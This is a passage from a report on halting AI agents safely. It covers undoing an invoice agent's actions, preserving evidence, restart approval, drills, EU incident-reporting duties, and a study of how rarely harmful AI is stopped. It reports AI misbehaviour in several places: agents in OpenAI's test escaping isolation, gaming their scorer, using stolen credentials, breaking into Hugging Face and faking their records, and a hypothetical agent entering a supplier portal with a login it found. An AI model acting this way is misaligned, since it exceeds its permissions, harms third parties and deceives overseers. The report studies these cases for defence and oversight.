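| Paid the invoice | Ask the bank to recall the money | The loss, if the fraudster has withdrawn it |
| Marked the invoice as paid | Mark it as disputed | Both entries in the ledger |
| Emailed the supplier a payment notice | Send a correction | A supplier who has read the first email |

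Existing research systems mostly undo actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which runs its compensating actions in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS, which keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent. Reverse order is a sensible default because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Here, though, it would mean sending the supplier a correction before asking for the money back. The payment recall is urgent and does not depend on the other steps, so it should come first.

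The queue has to stay frozen until the compensating actions are finished. If the firm marked a genuine invoice as unpaid while another sub-agent was still working, that sub-agent might pay it again. Compensating actions should also be safe to repeat, since their replies can go missing too. For example, the firm can safely set an invoice's status to "disputed" twice, but adding €8,000 back to a budget twice would leave the budget €8,000 too high.

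Finding everything that needs reversing can take the longest. Suppose the fraudster's account number entered the agent's memory three weeks ago. At 720 payments an hour, eight hours a day, the agent has made 86,400 payments in fifteen working days. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, recommends linking each external effect to the records that justified it. With such links, the firm could find the payments that used the false number, perhaps three in all. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism, so few systems are ready for this.

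### What evidence to preserve

Repairs can destroy evidence. Deleting the fraudster's account number from the agent's memory is necessary before a restart, but it also removes the clearest trace of how the fraud worked. The firm should copy everything first:

- the forged invoice in its original file, with the email that carried it
- the agent's memory, open sessions and queued work
- the model version, its settings and the standing instructions
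- the logs of the program and the gate, including which sub-agent started which
- the credentials issued and revoked, and the bank's replies
- the time of each step in the shutdown, and who ordered it

Open sessions may exist only in the running program, so the sequence copies them before ending the program. A category 0 stop may erase them. The firm should compute a digital fingerprint of each copy, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. It should store the copies where neither the agent nor the staff who ran it can change them. The retailer should also ask the laboratory on the same day to keep its records, because the laboratory may delete them on a schedule.

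The law offers little guidance on how to halt an agent without causing more harm. Perez found one partial rule among the instruments surveyed. Chinese measures from 2026 require a provider to store the relevant records when it limits or stops a humanlike AI service over a major security threat. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model's weights and telemetry (its operating data) after an order to stop.

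### Who may restart the agent, and on what proof

Aviation has the most developed practice for returning a halted system to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed "before further flight". Perez stresses that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone and did not have to wait for the accident investigation to finish. No AI instrument in the survey specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need. However, Anthropic's models returned in stages in 2026 after the company fixed a specific weakness.

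The invoice agent needs a smaller version of the same procedure. The retailer's head of finance and an engineer at the software firm should both approve the restart, since one knows the payments and the other knows the program. The agent's own report that it is ready should carry no weight. Before they approve, they should have seen that:

- the false account number is gone from the memory, and any other memory entry from the same source has passed a check
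- nobody is still waiting for the outcome of an earlier payment, and the backlog contains no duplicates
- the agent has new credentials, and the old ones no longer work
- a copy of the forged invoice, submitted on a test account, leads to a held payment

The last test matters most because it checks the repair against the fault that occurred. Kollmorgen gives a related rule for machines, which is that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. For an agent, that rules out releasing the entire backlog at once on restart. The agent could instead spend its first day preparing payments for the clerk to release, then work for a week under a lower spending limit.

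### Drills

The software firm can rehearse the sequence on a test account with a simulated bank. It starts ten sub-agents, disconnects one from the stop service, suppresses one of the bank's replies and slips in a forged invoice. Somebody at the retailer, who does not know when the drill will take place, has to notice the problem and press the button. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Result | What to do about it |
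|---|---|---|
| Time from the button to the last new payment order | 55 seconds | Acceptable with a 60-second lease |
| Sub-agents that received the stop command | 9 of 10 | The lease stopped the tenth; check that the firm's screen showed it as unconfirmed |
| Payments recovered from the preserved records | 196 of 200 | Find out why four are missing |
| Duplicate payments after the restart | 1 | Repair the retry rule before using the agent again |

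The people who respond to alarms need testing as much as the software does. Perez recounts that when alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate. The chemical release killed four workers. A drill is therefore too easy if the forged invoice triggers the only alarm of the day, and that alarm should arrive among the usual false ones.

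Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 is an early example of requiring written time estimates. According to Perez, developers had to describe their plan for rolling a system back and their means of turning features off, and state how long each would take to reach every endpoint (each place where the system runs). The standard set no maximum time. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, also recommends a rollback plan and support for turning features off, but does not require them. A more recent published figure is OpenAI's 35 seconds for cutting off its internal research jobs, which covers stopping the jobs but not undoing anything. The retailer should ask the software firm for its stopping time and its rollback time, both measured in drills.

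A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown procedure is reliable. After ten drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300, the upper limit is about 1%. The firm can reach 300 by automating the technical part of the drill and running it every night, as long as the faults vary between runs. Drills with people are more expensive, so two or three a year may be realistic, plus one whenever the firm changes the agent's model, tools or hosting.

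## When and how a shutdown must be reported

EU law requires serious harm to be reported but has no separate category for shutdowns. A software firm could therefore shut down thousands of agents without having to report it, and might have to file several reports about a harmful agent it never stopped. A shutdown still affects reporting, because stopping an agent early can keep an event below the legal threshold, and the shutdown log contains most of the facts a report needs.

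### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act treats an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, as serious if it directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
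- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must actually have happened. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is outside the definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official reading of these words. It covers only high-risk systems, but the definition is the same for models. According to the draft, a failure causes a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a human decision comes in between. For example, if a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan for that reason, the system has indirectly caused the refusal.

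The draft gives the other terms narrow meanings. A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, for example because it destroys specialised equipment or financial records that nobody can reliably restore. A serious outage that ends when staff restart a system would probably not count. A breach of fundamental rights must interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. One of the Commission's examples, a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, closely resembles a retailer's agent that refuses credit to customers with foreign surnames.

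### Who reports to whom

| Who reports | What triggers the report | Who receives it | Time limit | Practical effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a systemic-risk model, under Article 55(1)(c) | A serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the Code adds deadlines | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 73 | A serious incident | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 |
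| Deployer of a high-risk system, under Article 26(5) | A risk that obliges it to suspend use, or a serious incident | System provider and market surveillance authority | Without undue delay for a risk; immediately for an incident | December 2027 |

The model provider's reporting duty covers incidents during testing as well as after release. *Recital 115* of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". This also indicates that the duty applies to models even though Article 3(49) mentions only AI systems, but a recital guides interpretation and does not itself create duties.

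The 2026 postponement did not cover Article 73, but like the monitoring duty in Article 72, it can have little effect until the rules that make a system high-risk start to apply. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* leaves some doubt about when the 15-day reporting period starts. It runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The reference to the deployer may apply only when the deployer has to report for itself, for instance because it cannot reach the provider. A cautious software firm would still count from when the retailer's clerk became aware of the incident.

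Article 26(5) of the AI Act comes closest to making a shutdown reportable. It requires a deployer that suspends a high-risk agent because of a risk to give notice, even if nobody has been harmed. Article 20 puts a similar duty on the agent's provider once it learns of such a risk. Neither duty covers a stop made for another reason, such as a billing dispute.

Many companies fall outside all three routes. The ordinary invoice agent is not high-risk, so neither the software firm that provides it nor the retailer that uses it has to report anything under the AI Act, even if a fraud bankrupts the retailer. The bank has no duty under the Act either, although other laws may apply to it. Only the laboratory might have to report, and only if its model is in the systemic-risk class, but it knows less about what happened to the money than the software firm or the retailer.

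### What Commitment 9 requires

Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. For signatories of the Code of Practice, the details are in Commitment 9 of the European Commission's safety and security chapter. A signatory must look for incidents using methods such as those in Measure 3.5 and review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. It must also tell downstream companies and users about any direct channel for reporting incidents to the signatory or the authorities.

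The first report is due within a fixed time after the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

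A report requires only a reasonably likely causal link, not proof. The signatory can note in the report any information it does not have yet. The Code allows later reports only "in exceptional circumstances".

After the first report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Suppose the laboratory learns on 10 March that its model was involved in serious harm to property. The first report is due by 25 March and an update by 22 April. If the laboratory resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July. The signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

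Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved only once the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks connected with it. Shutting down the agent is therefore not enough, and the signatory could have to submit incident updates for months even if the agent stopped within a minute.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The first report must cover the first seven, and the final report must cover all nine. A good shutdown log supplies much of this, provided the software firm shares it with the laboratory:

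| Information in the report | What the shutdown log and preserved records supply |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Times of the first harmful action and the confirmed stop |
| 2. Harm and victims | The list of payments and other external effects |
| 3. Chain of events | Each proposed action, and what the gate did with it |
| 4. Model involved | The model version |
| 5. Evidence of the model's involvement | Where the firm keeps its copies, and their digital fingerprints |
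| 6. Response | Who ordered the stop, its scope and every confirmation |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Nothing directly; the laboratory has to write these |
| 8. Root cause | The model's inputs and outputs, and any safeguard that failed |
| 9. Related patterns | Earlier alarms and held payments, including near misses |

The laboratory's own records end with the model's proposed actions, so it would struggle to complete items 2 and 3 without the software firm. The contract between them should therefore set a deadline for the firm to hand over the log. A reply within five working days would come too late for an incident with a two-day deadline.

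### The reporting template and the draft guidelines

The Commission has issued a separate form for each type of provider. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the form for systemic-risk models to 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, points out a small fault in the form, which has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A provider should therefore state the type of report at the top, along with the date it became aware of its model's involvement.

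The guidelines for high-risk systems are less settled. The Act required the European Commission to issue them by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a draft reporting form on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but it does not bind the courts, and it expressly excludes incidents that model providers report under Article 55.

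### Three shutdowns of the invoice agent

Whether the invoice agent's shutdown leads to a report depends on what the agent did before it stopped. In all three cases below, the agent is not high-risk and the laboratory has signed the Code.

| | Forgery stopped in time | €3 million lost | Supplier's portal entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident under Article 3(49)? | No | Probably | Doubtful |
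| Report under the AI Act | None | Laboratory to AI Office | Laboratory to AI Office, as a precaution |
| Clock starts | Never | When the laboratory learns that its model was involved | When the laboratory learns that its model was involved |
| First report due | None | 15 days | 5 days |
| What the log has to prove | No payment left the account | Which payments were fraudulent, and why the agent made them | What the agent read and changed, and when its access ended |

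In the case without a loss, the gate in front of the bank holds a payment because the account is new. It holds two more within minutes, and the software stops the agent. Because nobody has lost anything, the event does not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

It may not even be a near miss under the Code, which defines one as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The agent would hardly have done serious harm to property by paying a single forged invoice, but it might have if hundreds had been waiting in the queue.

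Near misses have consequences for the laboratory under the Code, although no deadline applies to them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three. Near misses feed into the identification of systemic risks (Measure 2.1), and they can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework (Measure 1.3) or update its report on the model (Measure 7.6). Under Measure 9.2, data on near misses also belongs in the report on any serious incident connected with them. The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss, but possibly months later and as one figure among many.

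The software firm must be able to show that the stop came in time. If the bank's reply to one payment order is missing, the firm does not yet know whether the incident was a near miss or a loss.

In the case with the large loss, 400 forged invoices for €7,500 each arrive over a weekend. The agent pays them all before the clerk stops it on Monday, and the bank recovers nothing. The only category that fits is serious harm to property, but the main test in the European Commission's draft is awkward to apply to money. It asks whether damage leaves the property unusable for its purpose, with a loss of more than 5% of the purchase price. Stolen money is completely lost to its owner, so even a theft of €50 would pass. The scale of the loss therefore has to decide whether the harm is serious. Under the draft, seriousness generally depends on the scope and monetary value of the harm, and effects on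 people's livelihoods also count. A loss of €3 million is probably serious for a company whose employees might lose their jobs, and less clearly so for a large supermarket chain.

The laboratory could argue against reporting on two grounds. The first is that the agent did not malfunction, because the invoices matched real orders. This argument is weak, since the definition also covers incidents, and the draft gives unexpected behaviour as an example of these. The second is that an ordinary payment fraud has little to do with systemic risk, which the Code is meant to address. This argument is stronger, but Article 55 requires reports of "serious incidents" without limiting them to those involving systemic risk. The limited connection to systemic risk seems a better reason to keep the report short than to omit it.

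The laboratory may also never find out about the loss. The retailer and the software firm know about it but have no duty to report it, and the laboratory's 15 days begin only when it learns of its model's involvement. A contract can solve this by requiring the software firm to give a reason in every stop command it sends to the laboratory. If the reason is "agent paid 400 forged invoices", the laboratory will find it hard to argue later that it did not know.

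If the agent also scored customers' creditworthiness, it would be high-risk, and from December 2027 the software firm would have to report the loss to the national authority. Under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authority before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Deleting the false account number from the agent's memory could be such an alteration. The firm can still stop the agent at once, because an emergency halt is not an investigation. It should then copy the evidence and notify the authority before starting repairs. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

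In the supplier portal case, the gate has blocked the agent's payments, so the agent looks for another way to clear its invoices. It finds a login for a supplier's customer portal in an old email, signs in and marks several orders as paid. The portal also shows the names and addresses of the supplier's other customers. The supplier notices the strange login and calls the retailer, and the clerk stops the agent.

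The Code is inconsistent about break-ins of this kind. Commitment 9 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not list such breaches, and the Code's glossary says the Act's definition prevails if the Code differs from it. On a strict reading, the five-day limit therefore only shortens the deadline for reporting breaches that also caused one of the listed harms. Here, that harm could be an infringement of data protection obligations, since data protection is a fundamental right, but the draft guidance would require large-scale interference with that right.

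On a broader reading, a serious breach is reportable in itself. The Commission takes this view in its guidelines for model providers, but those guidelines are not binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The broader reading fits the purpose of the Code much better, because signatories must assess the risk of a model breaking into other companies' computers. The laboratory would be wise to report within five days and state that it does not concede the legal point.

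A signatory would lose little by reporting, since signatories recognise in the Code that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this recital helps to explain why OpenAI reported an episode in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the episode fits neither the Code's category of security breaches nor its categories of serious harm.

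Companies do not always file a report when in doubt. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Outside researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv also lists the wiki episode as unreported. That seems to be a mistake, since another spokesperson had acknowledged receiving a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

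### Other laws and their deadlines

The shortest deadline after a shutdown often comes from a law that does not mention AI.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | A significant incident at a company in a listed sector, such as energy, health or cloud computing | That company | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours |
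| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | The product's manufacturer | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | The developer of a frontier model | 72 hours |

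The supplier is responsible for the customer data in its portal, so its 72 hours to report under the GDPR probably begin when it discovers the agent's login. It is a victim of the break-in and has the least information about the agent, yet its deadline expires two days before the laboratory's. The software firm should send the supplier a log extract the same day, showing which records the agent opened, whether any are still in the agent's memory and when its access ended. If the agent has copied personal data into the software firm's systems, the retailer and the firm may also have duties under the GDPR.

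NIS2 has a lower reporting threshold than the AI Act in one respect, because an incident is significant if it has caused "or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption. An early shutdown therefore does not necessarily remove the duty to report. The directive also lets companies report near misses voluntarily. NIS2 would not cover most retailers, but it may cover a software firm that runs agents as a cloud service. The draft guidance treats a severe disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act only if an AI system caused the disruption and it is irreversible.

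The reporting duties in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* have applied to makers of hardware and software products since 11 September 2026. They would matter if the agent had got into the portal through a flaw in purchased software instead of with a stolen login. The software's maker might then have 24 hours to give an early warning. Even this is uncertain, because the act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and an agent trying to clear its invoices may not have a malicious person behind it.

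Outside the EU, the thresholds are mostly higher. Fischer and Presta find that no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois have largely adopted that definition, with a 72-hour deadline. All but one of California's categories require actual harm, such as death or injury after a loss of control. Under the exception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that hid from a stop command might qualify, even if it did no damage. The AI Act has no equivalent category. Perez adds that the American state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to stop a running system.

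A company with several deadlines should work to the shortest and reuse the same facts in each report. Within 24 hours, the software firm can write one page on what happened, when it stopped and what remains unknown. Each company can then adapt the page for its own authority.

### Should every emergency shutdown be reportable?

A shutdown is obvious at once, whereas lawyers may argue for weeks over whether a loss was serious. Reports of shutdowns would also arrive earlier than reports of harm. The Commission's draft gives early warning as the first aim of incident reporting, but requiring reports only after actual serious harm excludes most of the events that would provide that warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, as events that "did or could have caused harm".

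The main objection to reporting every full stop is the number of reports. In the earlier monitoring example, a million sessions led to about 19 full stops, of which about 10 were false alarms. If a thousand software firms each ran a million sessions a month, they would file roughly 220,000 reports a year. Reading them would occupy about 130 officials full-time at an hour per report, and more than half of the reports would concern an agent that was working properly. Counting every brief pause as a shutdown would raise the total to about 12 million. The draft guidance justifies its narrow reading of fundamental-rights incidents on similar grounds, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, likewise argued in its response to the draft that reporting should focus on genuinely serious harms, such as material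 effects on health and safety (BSA, 2025). Its members would bear much of the cost of reporting, but the figures above support its argument.

A reporting duty could also make companies slower to stop their agents. The earlier threshold for stopping an agent was *W* / (*W* + *H*), where *W* is the cost of a wrong stop and *H* the harm that a stop would prevent. If every stop also requires a report that costs *R*, the threshold rises to

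(*W* + *R*) / (*W* + *H*).

With the earlier figures of €200 and €20,000, the threshold without reporting is about 1%. If each report costs €2,000 in staff and legal time, the threshold rises to about 11%, and a cost-conscious firm will let the agent run through many alarms that would justify a stop if there were no reporting cost. If the report is an automatic entry that costs €20, the threshold rises only to about 1.1%.

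Reporting an incident can lead to a fine or further questions. The recital about wrongdoing does not protect a company from either, and act legal doubts whether even its limited promise will hold in practice. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the July break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. That may well have been justified, but it may also make other companies more reluctant to report.

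These objections apply much less to record-keeping than to individual reports with short deadlines. A reasonable rule would require companies to log every emergency shutdown and send the authorities automatic totals every quarter, including the number of false alarms. Companies would have to report an individual shutdown promptly only if it had failed, for example because the agent kept acting after a stop command, moved to another computer or used a credential that nobody had given it. Such failures are rare, and they reveal a weakness that other companies may share. This duty would also not discourage early stops, because it would arise only when a shutdown failed.

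OpenAI already publishes some of this information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded no information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. In September 2026, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. However, because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI chooses what to disclose, and the framework does not cover agents that other firms build.

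The AI Office can also question a laboratory about incidents, whether or not each one met the reporting threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU. But the Office has to know enough to ask, and it is unlikely to ask about an invoice agent that a clerk stopped in time, because neither the clerk nor the software firm had to tell anyone.

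## What happened when models and agents had to be stopped

In about 80% of the 1,213 recorded incidents in one study, nobody stopped the AI system while it was causing harm. Two cases from the summer of 2026 were recorded in much more detail. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff had several warnings but left the tests running or restarted them. In the other case, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no narrower control.

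### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop classification rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classify the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. Removing 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

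For each incident, the two models recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez counts this as an incident without a stop. The rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and this does count as a stop.

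The following table combines Perez's counts with figures that follow from the published percentages.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic tool | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

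Perez concludes that stopping harmful AI is mostly a legal and institutional problem. In 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists documented the racial skew in its predictions and defendants challenged it, but no court or agency halted it.

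The pattern reverses for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, though only six of those involved software agents. "Missing technology" also often meant that the system could not detect the danger. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky. A stop switch would not have helped, because the driver had not seen the trailer either. The invoice agent would have the same problem if its monitor could not recognise a forgery.

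In Perez's table, a stop was available in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, a pattern Perez gives less attention. That is more than half, compared with about a quarter for non-agentic tools. Telling people when to use the controls they already have may therefore matter as much as building new ones. This conclusion is tentative because the two models agreed about feasibility in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez lists the distinction between an unused stop and an absent one as one of the hardest to make.

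Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from an automatic cutoff inside the system. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud companies for 34. Perez found two incidents of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither incident resembles the deliberate evasion that some shutdown experiments test for.

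The data has limits. Stops that prevent harm seldom make the news and so seldom enter the database, which means the 80% does not estimate how often stops fail in general. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the two models had agreed, and changed the answer for five.

The split between law and technology is even weaker. Perez gives no measure of how well the models agreed on it, and one rule assigned deepfakes and similar content to the legal side. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening tools would move many of those cases to the technology side. Six software agents are also too few to support a general claim about them, and the May 2026 data predates the most important case.

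### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in closed environments with some of its usual safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of the AI evaluator and one from the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

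Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They tried to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues. They reached the internet through a shared store of software packages and then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the break-in. The company did not need permission to act on its own servers. It closed the flaws, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. When it published an account on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the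 attack.

The attack moved faster than most companies could respond. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the main intrusion to between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, and the agents went from one machine to administrator access on several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

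It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that activity wound down afterwards. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems, but some agents may have stopped only because their tests were over.

Hugging Face also had no means of halting the agents themselves, which ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had the means, and at least four occasions to use them:

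| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages through the package store, and unauthorised internet access | No halt appears in OpenAI's account |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a cyber test | On-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the package store, which had crashed | Took the store offline, revoked credentials, made repairs and resumed tests on 7 July |
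| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |

On 27 June a stop was available but nobody used it, as in 47 of Perez's agentic incidents. The staff had correctly identified the cause, and apparently considered the misbehaviour normal for a hacking test. Knowledge was also scattered. OpenAI acknowledges that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

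The restart on 7 July looks like the worse mistake. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents could still reach the rebuilt package store, and less than two days after it came back online they had found another way through it to the internet. Resubmitting the original forged invoice is a good test of a repaired invoice agent, because the forgery does not change in response to the repair. An agent that searches for new weaknesses needs a harder test, in which another capable agent attacks the repaired system before anyone approves the restart.

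OpenAI's first halt came about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents stole more credentials and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found one more version still in use. An AI laboratory with full control of its own computers therefore took ten days to find everything it wanted to stop. A software firm with an incomplete record of its sub-agents should expect the same problem on a smaller scale.

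The case also supports two precautions about evidence. The first is to keep logs that the agent cannot write to, because they are more reliable. METR found that agents had faked small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, usually to hide from the scorer how they had obtained an answer. The second is for companies that plan to investigate incidents with AI to check in advance that their model's safeguards will not block the material. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards did not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days.

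OpenAI has since adopted a rule that its safety, security and research teams, when paged about a severe alert, are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Such a rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the staff knew that the alert was genuine. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools that halt work by type of agent or test. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

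Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that estimate. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. The investigators spent six days on the premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although they state that it removed nothing important without saying so.

OpenAI locked the model family's weights in restricted storage and decides separately whether each kind of work may resume, with limits on network access and required monitoring and review. It did not automatically approve even the lower-risk cyber tests. It is also specifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. Before July, it had left these responsibilities too vague.

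### Whether OpenAI had to report it in the EU

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, after the two companies found the same stolen credentials in separate investigations, and told the public a day later. It is less certain whether OpenAI also had to report to the AI Office. That depends partly on whether a break-in of this kind meets the legal definition of a serious incident, and partly on the models involved.

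The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face machine, and another copied part of a private dataset. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public by 9 July, two days before the main intrusion. The agents in the test used it with fewer safeguards than customers get, but the reporting duty concerns the model and includes incidents during development. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU by then, its part in the break-in seems a stronger basis for a report than the research model's.

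The AI Office could do little at the time, because its enforcement powers did not start until August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the first autonomous intrusion on record with silence. The Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team, and the Commission has proposed 38 more.

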